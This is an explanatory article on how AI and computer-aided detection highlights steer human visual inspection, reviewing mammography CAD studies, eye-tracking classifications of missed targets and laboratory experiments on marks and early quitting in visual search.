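# How AI highlights narrow human visual inspection

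## Searching an image with an AI that points

Visual inspection means searching an image or scene for something harmful or faulty, such as a tumour in an X-ray or a crack in a bridge. In many inspection jobs, an AI system now also analyses the image and draws a box, circle, outline or heatmap over any region it rates as suspicious, but a person still makes the final decision. These marks, called highlights, draw the inspector's eyes to the marked regions and can reduce the attention given to the rest of the image.

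For example, a radiologist might read a screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, on which the software has drawn a single circle. She looks at the circled spot and correctly dismisses it as overlapping normal tissue. She then glances over the rest of the image and clears it, missing a small cancer in an unmarked part of the same breast. She missed it because she searched the area outside the circle less thoroughly than she would have searched an image without marks.

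Anchoring on a highlight is the error of checking the region the AI marked and searching the rest of the image less than one would have without the mark. A single missed cancer cannot establish this effect, because the person might have missed it without the mark too. Showing it requires comparing readings of similar images with and without marks. In laboratory experiments that make this comparison, people miss unmarked targets more often when a mark appears elsewhere in the image.

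Psychologists mostly use "anchoring" for numerical estimates. People who have just seen a high number tend to give a higher estimate of an unknown quantity than people who have just seen a low one. A highlight changes where people look, rather than shifting their estimate along a scale. Its effect also differs from belief in an AI's verdict on the whole image, because the radiologist in the example rejected the software's suggestion outright and still made the error.

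### Five possible outcomes

How much a mark helps or harms depends on where it falls and on whether the image contains a target (the thing the inspector is looking for).

| Outcome | Target in the image? | Mark | What the inspector has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | Yes | On the target | Accept the mark |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | On a harmless region, none on the target | Reject the mark and find the target unaided |
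| Unmarked target, no mark at all | Yes | None | Find the target unaided |
| False alarm | No | On a harmless region | Reject the mark and clear the image |
| Correct silence | No | None | Clear the image |

A misplaced highlight and a false alarm look the same to the inspector because both mark a harmless spot. The inspector can tell them apart only by searching the rest of the image. When an image has a target but no marks, the inspector has no mark to anchor on, but may take the absence of marks to mean the image is clear. Images with several marks or several targets can belong to more than one row.

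*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) describes a blind re-reading of 120 mammography cases that gives some idea of how often these outcomes occur in difficult cases. Thirty-one of the women had interval cancers, which surfaced after a radiologist had cleared the mammogram. The software placed 340 marks, or 2.8 per case. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, but not in the other 15. Of the 89 women without cancer, 73 had at least one mark. If stray marks were as common in the cancer cases, about 12 of the 15 unmarked cancers came with a misplaced highlight and about three with no mark. Those two figures are extrapolations, and the software probably missed more cancers than it would in ordinary screening, because a radiologist had already cleared these mammograms.

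Marks were also common in a larger sample of 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones from two screening centres, where 64% of all the cases had at least one, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008). Women whose mammograms had a mark were more likely to be recalled for further tests, even if they did not have cancer. This does not prove that the marks influenced the decisions, because radiologists may well have found the same spots suspicious without them.

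### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography has the longest record of people working with marks. Software that marks suspicious regions in medical images is called computer-aided detection, or CAD, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it for mammograms in 1998. In 2001 American radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists read 74% of mammograms with it, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (2023). Under the FDA's conditions, radiologists must interpret the mammogram before they see the marks and must not drop a finding of their own because the software did not mark it, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

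Early results were encouraging. The same review summarises a study by Freer and Ulissey, who followed 12,860 patients at a community breast centre. With CAD, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%, while the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Of the 49 cancers, the radiologists alone found 41 and the software marked 40. The radiologists added the other eight, which account for the 19.5% increase, after checking the software's marks, so all nine cancers that the software missed were among the 41 they had already found.

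That design was poorly suited to detecting anchoring. Each radiologist recorded a reading without marks, then looked at the marks and could add to the reading. A cancer noted in the first reading stayed in the count, so the marks could do little except help. If the radiologists searched less carefully the first time because they knew marks were coming, the study could not have detected it, since that first reading was its only baseline. The radiologists also dismissed 97.4% of the marks, so day-to-day work with CAD consisted mostly of checking marked spots and finding nothing there.

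Studies of whole populations were less favourable. Fenton and other researchers compared community facilities between 1998 and 2002 and found lower overall accuracy with CAD, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. A larger analysis, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), covered 1.6 million film mammograms of 684,956 women from 1998 to 2006. Twenty-five of the 90 centres used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that introduced CAD, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, or about five extra recalls per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, did not measurably change.

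Medicare data were somewhat more favorable to CAD. Among more than 163,000 women aged 67 to 89, The ASCO Post reported, CAD was associated with 6% more diagnoses of early-stage invasive cancer and 17% more of ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive lesion of the milk ducts. But women without cancer also had 19% more follow-up imaging and 10% more biopsies.

CAD still showed no benefit after mammography switched from film to digital. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital screening mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could easily explain, and specificity was almost identical at 91.6% and 91.4%. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it, at 83.3% against 89.6%. This result needs caution because it comes from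 a subgroup, the mammograms were not randomly assigned, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder ones.

The older software relied largely on features that engineers specified by hand, while newer systems learn from large collections of labelled images. Many of the newer products also score the whole examination, but they still outline regions or lay a heatmap over them, so the older question about marks remains. The population studies cannot answer it because they count cancers and recalls but do not record where anyone looked. Unchanged average sensitivity could mean either that marks have no effect or that radiologists find more of the cancers the software marks and fewer of those it does not.

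### Three ways to miss a target

Separating those two possibilities requires knowing how a particular target came to be missed. In the 1970s Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded the eye movements of radiologists who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancers. They sorted the misses by how long the eyes had rested close to the nodule. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the criteria, which use degrees of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length):

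- **Search error:** the eyes never came within 2.8° of the nodule.
- **Recognition error:** the eyes came within 2.8°, but for less than 600 milliseconds. The radiologist looked and did not pick the nodule out from its background.
- **Decision error:** the eyes stayed within 2.8° for longer than 600 milliseconds. The radiologist presumably noticed the nodule and judged it harmless.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so in most cases the radiologist had looked at the nodule.

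Recognition errors are the least intuitive of the three, but a well-known experiment makes them easier to believe. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes how 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices through the body, for nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds.

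A single cut-off separates recognition errors from decision errors only roughly. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so 600 milliseconds may be ample for one and too short for another. Kundel and Nodine's percentages come from chest X-rays, and the proportions differ for other kinds of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, reports that decision errors make up a fairly small share of the misses in lung screening by CT, and that search errors almost vanish when radiologists watch a virtual flight through the colon.

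If anchoring on a highlight cuts the search short, the extra misses should be mainly search errors, because the eyes never reach the unmarked target. A hurried pass over the rest of the image could also add recognition errors. Anchoring explains decision errors poorly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that when radiologists looked at a nodule on a chest X-ray and still missed it, they had looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average. Advice to search more widely would do little for a radiologist who has already looked at a cancer for that long.

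### What an eye tracker measures

People are poor at reporting where they have looked. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. So a radiologist who has skipped half an image may believe she searched all of it.

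An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking. It shines invisible infrared light onto the eye, films the reflection from the cornea, and calculates the point of gaze from the reflection's position relative to the centre of the pupil. Software then divides the record into fixations, which must last some minimum time such as a tenth of a second, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. Dwell time is the total length of all fixations within a region. A researcher can draw one region around the AI's mark and another around the target, then measure how long the person looked at each and whether they looked at the target at all.

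Coverage describes the search as a whole. It is the share of the image that lies within a set distance of at least one fixation. To compute it, a program draws a disc of radius *r* around every fixation, merges the discs so that overlaps count only once, and divides the merged area by the area of the image:

*C*(*r*) = area of (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ) inside the image ÷ area of the image

Here *D*ᵢ is the disc around the *i*-th of *n* fixations. The disc represents the useful field of view, the area around the point of fixation within which a person can detect the target without moving their eyes. Researchers have to assume a radius, and the coverage depends heavily on their choice. Suppose that an image measures 30° by 20° and a person makes ten fixations whose discs do not overlap. The coverage is 64% with a radius of 3.5° and 41% with a radius of 2.8°, the distance in Kundel and Nodine's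 criteria.

No single radius is correct for the useful field of view, which shrinks when the target is small or crowded by other structures. Kundel and colleagues found a radius of 3.5° most effective for faint lung nodules. In another experiment, which showed chest X-rays for only 300 milliseconds, detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° from the point of fixation. Wu and Wolfe therefore advise caution about claims that a person examined a given percentage of an image. They put more trust in comparisons, such as the finding that people covered more of an image in one condition than in another, provided that the useful field of view stays the same in both. Studies of highlights depend on this assumption. If a highlight also narrowed the field around each fixation, the calculated drop in coverage would understate the real one.

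Full coverage is not the ideal. Experts look at less of an image than novices do because they know where a target is unlikely to be. In one study of lung CT, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. A mark that reduces coverage may save time on regions that did not need a look, so lower coverage is evidence of harm only if people also miss more of the unmarked targets.

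## How a highlight changes where people look

A highlight draws people's eyes to the marked region early and keeps them there longer while they judge what is inside. Experiments agree on both effects. People may then look less at the rest of the image, where they miss unmarked targets, but experiments agree much less on how this happens.

### Why the eyes go to the mark first

A person looking at an image sees something everywhere at once but can recognise only a few objects at a time, so some process has to choose which object comes next. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) proposes that the visual system rates every location by how much it deserves attention, and that these ratings together form a priority map. In this theory, attention goes first to the highest-rated location. If the object there is not the target, attention moves to the next highest, until the person finds the target or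 gives up.

Attention can move while the eyes stay still. Wolfe estimates that attention selects about 20 objects a second, while the eyes make only three or four fixations a second. Recognising an object takes more than 150 milliseconds, so people must be recognising several at once. He compares this to a car wash, where cars enter and leave one by one but several are inside together.

Five kinds of information feed the map. One is salience, the degree to which a spot stands out from its surroundings. Another is the searcher's goal: somebody looking for a banana gives priority to things that are yellow and curved. Recent history counts too, because people return more readily to features they have just attended to, and so does value, because features that have brought a reward attract more attention. Knowledge of the scene is the last source. Somebody looking for a toothbrush looks near the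 sink. The theory combines the five in a weighted average, which in symbols is

*P* = *w*₁*S* + *w*₂*G* + *w*₃*H* + *w*₄*V* + *w*₅*C*

Here *P* is the priority of one location, and *S*, *G*, *H*, *V* and *C* are its ratings from salience, goals, history, value and scene knowledge. The weights *w* determine how much each source counts. The ratings and weights change during the search.

An AI mark could raise the priority of its location in several ways. A coloured box on a grey X-ray is salient, and an inspector who knows that boxes often surround targets may look for them deliberately. Each time a box turns out to hold a target, the next box attracts more attention because of that history and the value the inspector has learned to attach to boxes. Appearance is therefore only one of the influences, so "priority map" fits better here than "salience map". *Terms of debate*, a glossary for research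 on visual distraction, reserves "salience map" for maps that depend only on how distinctive things look.

Salience guides attention strongly but briefly, according to experiments by Donk and van Zoest that Wolfe cites. He suggests that this helps explain why people do not get stuck on conspicuous but irrelevant spots. A box that relied on salience alone would attract a first look and then lose most of its effect. The inspector's knowledge of what the box means does not fade in the same way.

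Raising the priority of one location does not by itself make anyone miss a target elsewhere. Suppose that a harmless spot has a priority of 0.5 and a faint tumour in another part of the image has 0.6. Without a box, the radiologist looks at the tumour first. A box around the harmless spot raises its priority to 0.8, so she looks there first, but the tumour stays at 0.6 and comes second. If she kept searching in order of priority, the box would only delay her by the time it took to check one spot. She would miss the tumour only if something else also happened. She might stop before she reaches it, or look close to it and fail to see it.

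A box that stays on the screen could draw an inspector's eyes back after they have dismissed what is inside it, because people have poor memory for where they have already looked. Wolfe assumes that people keep track of only about the last four to six objects they rejected, and *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* notes that observers often look at the same objects repeatedly before they find a simple target.

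### A T among Ls

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, recorded eye movements to find out how marks affect a search. Their 47 observers, who had no training in reading medical images, looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. Half of the displays contained one T. Observers clicked on the T if they found it and on a button labelled "absent" if they did not.

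The researchers placed the marks themselves, without AI, on 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, and told the observers that the marks would sometimes miss the T or fall on an L. In each of two experiments, half of the observers (about a dozen people) searched with marks, and the other half searched the same displays without them. Real software tends to miss the harder targets, so people might miss its unmarked targets more often for that reason alone. Here both groups searched the same displays, so the Ts left unmarked for one group were no harder in themselves than the same Ts were for the other.

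Looking at the marked letters first was sensible, though one T in four was unmarked. At these rates, a mark multiplied the odds that a letter was the T by 7.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.10), and the absence of a mark multiplied them by about 0.28 (0.25 ÷ 0.90).

In the first experiment the noise was heavy, but a T was easy to tell from an L once the observer had found it. Observers first looked at a marked T after 530 milliseconds on average, and at an unmarked T after 1,918 milliseconds. At three or four fixations a second, they reached a marked T on about the second fixation and an unmarked one between the sixth and the eighth. According to research that Wolfe describes, even guidance by a simple feature such as colour needs 200 to 300 milliseconds to take full effect, so observers looked at the marked letter almost as soon as the mark could have guided them.

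Observers with marks found 97% of the marked Ts but only 56% of the unmarked ones, while observers without marks found 81%. A misplaced or missing mark therefore raised the miss rate from 19% to 44%. Weighted by how many Ts had marks, the overall detection rate was about 87% with marks and 81% without. This is slightly more favourable than Drew's own summary in Ridley (2012), *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the gain on marked targets and the loss on unmarked ones roughly balanced.

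### Does the time come from the rest of the image?

The marks did not measurably change total search time. Drew and colleagues concluded that people do a fixed amount of searching on each image, so any time they spend on marks leaves less for everything else. Under this fixed-resource account, an observer who gives each display ten seconds and spends three on marked letters has seven left for the unmarked ones.

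The equal search times support this account only weakly, because an experiment with about a dozen people in each group could have missed a modest difference. The account also predicts that people who have less time for the unmarked parts of the display will look at less of the display. Eye tracking can test this prediction more directly.

Observers covered slightly less of the image with marks (40.5%) than without them (42.4%). This difference disappeared when the researchers assumed a wider field of view around each fixation. It is also far too small to explain the missed Ts. If the chance of finding a T were proportional to coverage, the detection rate would have dropped from 81% to about 77%, but observers found only 56% of the unmarked Ts.

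The second experiment fits the account even less well. The noise was lighter but the Ts and Ls looked more alike, so the letters were easy to find but hard to identify. Marks reduced coverage by 6.7 percentage points, more than three times as much as in the first experiment. Yet observers with marks did not miss significantly more unmarked Ts than observers without them.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
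|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Heavy | Lighter |
| Ts and Ls | Easy to tell apart | More alike |
| Main difficulty | Finding the letters | Identifying the letters |
| Coverage without marks | 42.4% | 38.5% |
| Coverage with marks | 40.5% | 31.8% |
| More misses of unmarked Ts with marks | Yes | No significant difference |

This mismatch probably arises because coverage measures area, while finding the T depends on checking letters. When the letters stand out from the background, an observer can ignore the empty space between them, which lowers coverage but may not mean that the observer missed any letters. When noise hides the letters, any patch the observer skips could contain the T. Noise also shrinks the useful field of view, so the observer may have been unable to see a T in some of the patches counted as covered.

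This explanation fits both experiments, but neither tested it. The two sets of displays differed in both noise and similarity. The second experiment's groups were also small, so its non-significant result doesn't rule out moderate harm. Even so, that experiment is a reason not to treat lower coverage alone as evidence of harm.

Marks may also be unsafe when targets are easy to find, because they might change how people judge an object after finding it. In the first experiment of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when an incorrect cue was present, which is a decision error rather than a search error. Only some of the same laboratory's other experiments have produced this effect.

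### Inside and outside the circle

Marks can also reduce what people notice in a single glance, which is too short for them to divide their time between parts of the image. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) showed this in several small experiments with radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) who had read X-rays for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers chose the marked regions themselves, drawing a black circle 5° across around either a faint simulated tumour or a matching spot on a tumour-free image.

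In the basic version, two short lines on a blank screen first showed the resident which region to judge. The resident looked at that spot and pressed a button, and the chest X-ray appeared for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move. Only some of the X-rays had a circle around the region. Because the lines had already shown the location, any benefit from the circle had to come from the boundary it marked.

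The benefit was large. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Residents who searched the X-rays freely for 15 seconds scored 0.50, so the tumours were too faint for them to find unaided. They scored 0.61 with the lines alone and 0.77 with the lines and the circle. The circle helped just as much in a second experiment, in which other residents saw the X-rays for two seconds and could move their eyes.

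Two more experiments examined the circle's effect. In the first, which recorded eye movements during longer viewing, fixations were closer together with a circle, and 15% of them landed on the tumour, compared with 8% without one. In the second, the researchers blanked out parts of the X-ray outside the region. Without a circle, replacing three-quarters of the surrounding pixels with plain grey cut the rate of false reports from 43% to 29%. With a circle, the rate was already 30% on the complete X-ray, and blanking out the surroundings made no significant difference to accuracy. The circle seemed to have much the same effect as removing the surroundings. In *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition in chest radiographs*, Krupinski also attributes the circle's effect to isolating the region from the rest of the image.

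This isolation helps a resident judge a single region, because nearby ribs and blood vessels can look like tumours. It becomes a problem when a second tumour lies outside the circle. In the last experiment, the researchers placed extra tumours in a ring within 2.5° of the edge of the region. They told four residents that a tumour was equally likely inside the region and in the ring, and asked for a separate decision about each.

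| | Without a circle | With a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found inside the region | 59% | 81% |
| False reports inside the region | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours found in the ring outside | 35% | 18% |
| False reports in the ring outside | 16% | 15% |

The circle halved the residents' detection of tumours in the ring outside it, even though they knew they were supposed to judge the ring as well. They made almost as many false reports there as before, so greater reluctance to report a tumour alone does not explain the drop. With a circle present, they reported a tumour in the ring 18% of the time when there was one and 15% of the time when there was none, so they could barely tell the two cases apart.

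The loss most likely occurred because the circle narrowed the residents' attention while their eyes stayed in the same place. A shortage of search time cannot explain it, because each X-ray was on the screen for only a fifth of a second with or without the circle. Nor did the loss depend on finding a tumour inside the circle, since residents reported tumours outside it equally often whether or not they had reported one inside.

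Such narrowing could help explain why observers in the first letter experiment missed so many unmarked Ts while their coverage hardly changed. If a mark reduced by a fifth the radius within which a person can spot a target, the area around the fixation where they could spot one would shrink by 36%, because area depends on the square of the radius (0.8² = 0.64), but the calculated coverage would stay the same. However, Krupinski's residents were looking at the circled region when they missed the tumours outside it, so that experiment gives no reason to expect the field to stay narrow once the eyes have moved to an unmarked part of the image.

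The numbers behind this result are small. Four residents each judged 20 outside tumours in each condition, so the fall from 35% to 18% means they found about 14 of 80 tumours instead of about 28. That difference was significant in a test of proportions, but the drop in overall accuracy in the ring, from 0.62 to 0.56 on the ROC measure, was not.

The shape of the mark also made a difference. In a companion study that Krupinski and colleagues summarise, the same observers judged the same locations with several kinds of cue, including a dashed circle. Only the complete circle greatly improved performance. With the less complete cues, observers tended to find more tumours but also made more false reports than with the full circle. A closed outline therefore seems better at shutting out the surroundings, which helps when the mark is correct and could hurt when it is misplaced. The companion study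 provides evidence only for the benefit. The residents who missed tumours in the ring saw only complete circles, so it is unknown whether they would have missed fewer with a dashed outline. These results also do not carry over easily to heatmaps, which colour a region without drawing a sharp edge around it.

### When people take more time

Radiologists do not always search a fixed amount. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays twice, once with highlight boxes and once without. The boxes were simulated, but the radiologists believed they came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The main analysis used only the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly surrounded a nodule or mass.

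With a box, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also took 4.9 seconds longer overall, spending about 3.6 of those seconds outside the lesion, and their gaze covered more of the lungs. Under the fixed-resource account, the extra time on the lesion should have left less for the rest of the X-ray.

Some of that additional time may be due to the order of the sessions rather than the boxes. All three radiologists saw the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. They may have been faster the second time because they were used to the task or remembered some of the images. But familiarity would not explain why they found the lesion sooner in the first session, since it should have helped them more in the second.

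The researchers also did not analyse eye movements in the case that matters most for anchoring, where a lesion is unmarked and the box is somewhere else. They included only 12 such X-rays. On a correctly marked X-ray with a single lesion, a radiologist who takes longer to confirm the finding loses only time. Three radiologists spent extra time on correct boxes, but this does not show that others would spend extra time on a wrong box after rejecting it.

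The study does cast doubt on the idea that the total amount of searching is fixed. People can extend a search when a mark gives them something to check, and the observers in the letter experiments may have kept their total constant because they had many similar displays to get through and little reason to linger. The amount of searching would then depend on when a person decides to stop. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested simple marks in an artificial task modelled on mammography screening. The marks reduced detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare, as cancers are in screening, than when half of the images contained one.

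## Why people stop after checking the highlight

People can stop searching once they find their target, but until then they could always look a little longer, so they have to choose when to give up. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes this choice as a trade between the time people save by leaving some places unsearched and the risk of missing a target there. Psychologists call this stopping point the quitting threshold. If checking a mark with no target makes people reach it sooner, they will miss unmarked targets even when they have plenty of time left.

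### How a search ends without a find

People do not always follow the simplest rule for ending a search, which is to check every object and then stop. *Competitive guided search* (Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues, 2013) shows this with data from an experiment in which people looked for a 2 among 5s. If people had checked every digit before answering "absent", most of those answers would have taken longer than the responses when they found the 2. But the two sets of response times overlapped heavily, so people must often have stopped before checking every digit.

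A simple timer cannot explain when people stop either. If people gave up when an internal clock ran out, regardless of what they had checked, the clock would have to run slowly at times, because people find some targets later than they typically answer "absent". It should run fast about equally often, ending the search before they find the target. There would then be roughly one miss for every late find, but people miss far fewer targets than that, so the decision to stop must depend on how the search is going.

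In 1996 Chun and Wolfe proposed that people check only the objects whose priority exceeds a cut-off. As Moran and colleagues summarise the model, a cut-off that excludes a quarter of the objects leaves on average 6 to check in a display of 8, or 12 in a display of 16. In Wolfe's Guided Search 6.0, a quitting signal instead builds up during the search, and the search ends when the signal reaches a threshold.

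Moran and colleagues treat stopping as a competition. Every object has a weight *w*, much like its priority in Guided Search. Giving up has a weight of its own, *q*. Before each new check, the chance of giving up is

*p* = *q* ÷ (*q* + Σ*w*)

where Σ*w* is the total weight of the objects that the person has not yet rejected. If the search continues, each remaining object's chance of coming next is its share of Σ*w*. At the start *q* is zero, so nobody gives up before checking something. Each rejection removes one object's weight from the total and adds a fixed amount, Δ, to *q*. Both changes make stopping more likely, and once the person has rejected everything, *p* equals 1.

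For example, in a display of 12 letters that each have a weight of 1, with Δ set to 0.2, the chance of stopping is 2% after one rejection, 17% after six and 69% after 11. If one of the letters is a target and the person always recognises it when they check it, they will still miss it in 41% of such displays because they stop too early.

Moran and colleagues assume that people choose Δ to suit the task. When a target is so conspicuous that people nearly always check it first, Δ can be large, because if the first check finds nothing, there is very unlikely to be a target elsewhere. The same reasoning could apply to AI marks, although the model was not built for them. If marks nearly always surround the target, an empty mark is good evidence that there is no target.

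The effort of answering also affects when people stop searching. In *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search*, participants who had to press three keys to answer "absent" took longer to give that answer and missed fewer targets.

The model fits response times and errors in three standard search tasks, but some of its assumptions are doubtful. For example, it assumes that searchers remember every object they have rejected, which people do not. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that radiologists never looked at about a third of the nodules they missed in lung cancer screening. This suggests that people often stop without knowing what they haven't searched.

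It is also unclear how people set the threshold. In Guided Search and similar models, people adjust it over many displays. Wolfe and three co-workers ran an experiment that mixed four search tasks at random (*Visual Search 1*, a 2024 collection of Vision Sciences Society conference abstracts). They found no sign that people were learning when to quit, yet "absent" answers were no worse than usual. They concluded that the standard accounts of stopping may be wrong.

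*Distractor Dwelling, Skipping, and Revisiting Determine Target Absent Performance in Difficult Visual Search* found that response time depends on both how many objects people check and how long they spend on each. A faster "absent" answer may therefore mean that a person checked fewer objects or that they spent less time on each, and response time alone doesn't show which.

### Conspicuous objects that shorten a search

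Jeff Moher's *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search* (2020) showed that an object can shorten a search even when it has nothing to do with the target. People looked for a vertical blue bar, present in half of the displays, among tilted blue bars. In half of the displays, one of the tilted bars was red and twice as large as the others, and it appeared a tenth of a second after them but was never the target.

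In an experiment with 200 participants, Moher found that a salient distractor made people slower to find the target, as earlier experiments had shown, but also quicker to answer "absent". *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* (Becker, Moher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time for that answer fell from 1,451 to 1,380 milliseconds, while the miss rate rose from 8.8% to 12.6%. Moher took the faster "absent" answers and additional misses together as a sign that people were giving up sooner, which he called early quitting. He found the same pattern in another 200 people when only a fifth of the displays contained a target, and in 75 people who did an easier search.

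In another Vision Sciences Society abstract, Moher and his co-workers reported from eye tracking that when the conspicuous object was there, people made fewer eye movements before answering "absent" and searched a smaller part of the display. They seldom looked at the object itself. Shaikh (2022), in *Investigating Distractor-induced Effects in Visual Search Utilizing Eye-Tracking*, had also found that people tended to avoid looking at a conspicuous object.

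In some of the additional misses, people never looked at the target, as one would expect if they stopped too soon. In others, they looked at it but failed to recognise it. Stopping early explains these misses less well, and Moher's group suggested that the effort of ignoring the conspicuous object had left people with less attention for everything else.

Other laboratories have since repeated the main result, but it has limits. Becker and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the red bar was no larger than the other bars, and when the red bar appeared in only 10% of displays. The effect did not depend on the bar appearing late. In *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy modulates but does not abolish the distractor-induced quitting effect*, telling people to favour speed or accuracy changed the effect but did not remove it.

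The limit most relevant to AI marks is that the effect depends on what the conspicuous object looks like. Becker and colleagues made the red bar vertical, like the target, in some displays. The 36 students in their first experiment then took longer to answer "absent" and missed fewer targets. In a second experiment, with 53 people online, the vertical bar again slowed "absent" answers but did not change the miss rate.

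A Chinese team, Peng, He and colleagues (2025), independently obtained similar results in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting*. They tested 20 students with a tilted red bar, which made the students answer "absent" 46 milliseconds sooner and raised their miss rate from 6.8% to 11.7%. Another 20 students saw a vertical red bar, which made them answer "absent" about 39 milliseconds later and left their miss rate unchanged.

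Becker and colleagues doubt that the quitting threshold moves. They describe a search as a running total of evidence that starts between two boundaries, "present" and "absent". Each rejected object moves the total a little towards "absent", and finding the target moves it quickly towards "present". A conspicuous object that is clearly not the target pushes the total towards "absent" early, so the person needs fewer further rejections to reach that boundary. A conspicuous object that resembles the target pushes the total towards "present" instead.

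Becker and colleagues' computer simulation puts each threshold 100 units from the start and moves the total by an average of two units every 25 milliseconds while the person is rejecting objects. Without random variation, reaching "absent" takes 50 steps, or 1.25 seconds. An early push of ten units would shorten this by five steps, or 125 milliseconds. They prefer the early push to a lower threshold because thresholds in such models normally stay fixed for the whole task, and this one would have to drop during a search, as soon as the person saw the red bar. Both explanations predict faster "absent" answers and more misses when the object is clearly not a target, so those results can't distinguish between them. The reversal with a vertical bar favours the early push.

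These results do not apply directly to AI marks. Detection software usually marks spots that resemble targets, and the experiments with vertical bars suggest that such resemblance makes people search longer. A mark also gives the inspector some information about whether a target is present, which the red bar did not.

### Reliable and unreliable marks

In a 2024 follow-up, Moher's group tested marks that sometimes pointed to the target. They had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Nearly all of the 176 participants took part online. The researchers excluded five who did worse than guessing and eight who let too many displays time out, leaving 163.

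Each participant searched 300 displays of 12 letters on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T, and all the other letters were Ls. The researchers simulated the AI by drawing a red circle around one letter in some displays. They divided the participants into three groups that saw the same images:

- **No marks:** the displays had no circles.
- **Reliable marks:** when there was a T, the circle was on the T in 75% of displays and on an L in the other 25%.
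- **Unreliable marks:** when there was a T, the circle was on the T in 25% of displays and on an L in the other 75%.

In both groups with marks, half of the displays without a T had a circle around an L. The instructions said only that circles would sometimes surround the T, so people had to learn how reliable the circles were.

| | No marks | Unreliable marks | Reliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
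| Ts found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "absent", images with a circle | 4.45 s | 4.51 s | 3.28 s |
| Time to answer "absent", images without a circle | 4.38 s | 4.43 s | 3.53 s |

The group without marks never saw a circle. Its times in the last two rows are for the same images that the other groups saw with or without one.

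Reliable marks helped overall, but when the circle was on an L, people who had them found only 42% of the Ts, compared with 63% in the group without marks. They also took 1.2 seconds less to answer "absent" when an image had a circle but no T. Unreliable marks had neither effect, although people used them. That group found a circled T in 2.4 seconds, while the group without marks took 3.3 seconds to find a T.

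Moran's rule suggests roughly how much weight people gave to an empty circle. The imaginary searcher described earlier misses 41% of the targets among 12 letters. Suppose a misplaced mark makes the searcher check a harmless letter first. The miss rate rises to only 45% if that rejection counts like any other, but to 60% if it counts as much as five ordinary rejections. The actual miss rates were 37% without marks and 58% with a reliable mark in the wrong place. One extra rejection of ordinary weight is therefore not enough to explain the rise. The weights in this example are invented, though, and other changes in the stopping rule could produce the same rise.

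The researchers had predicted that a misplaced circle would delay finding the T, since people would start with the wrong letter, but the delay was too small to be statistically significant. They suggest that the circle may have made people start searching sooner. Early quitting could also hide a delay, because the average times include only successful searches. People who give up early miss the Ts that would have taken longest to find, which lowers the average.

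*Early quitting in visual search* (Mbithi, Warren and colleagues, 2025), a student conference abstract from the same laboratory, reports a similar loss. When a circle surrounded the wrong letter, people answered correctly in 50% of displays, against 66% without marks. Another group saw a red cross at one letter's location for half a second before the display appeared. When the cross was in the wrong place, accuracy was 56%. A misplaced mark can therefore reduce accuracy even if it disappears before the search begins.

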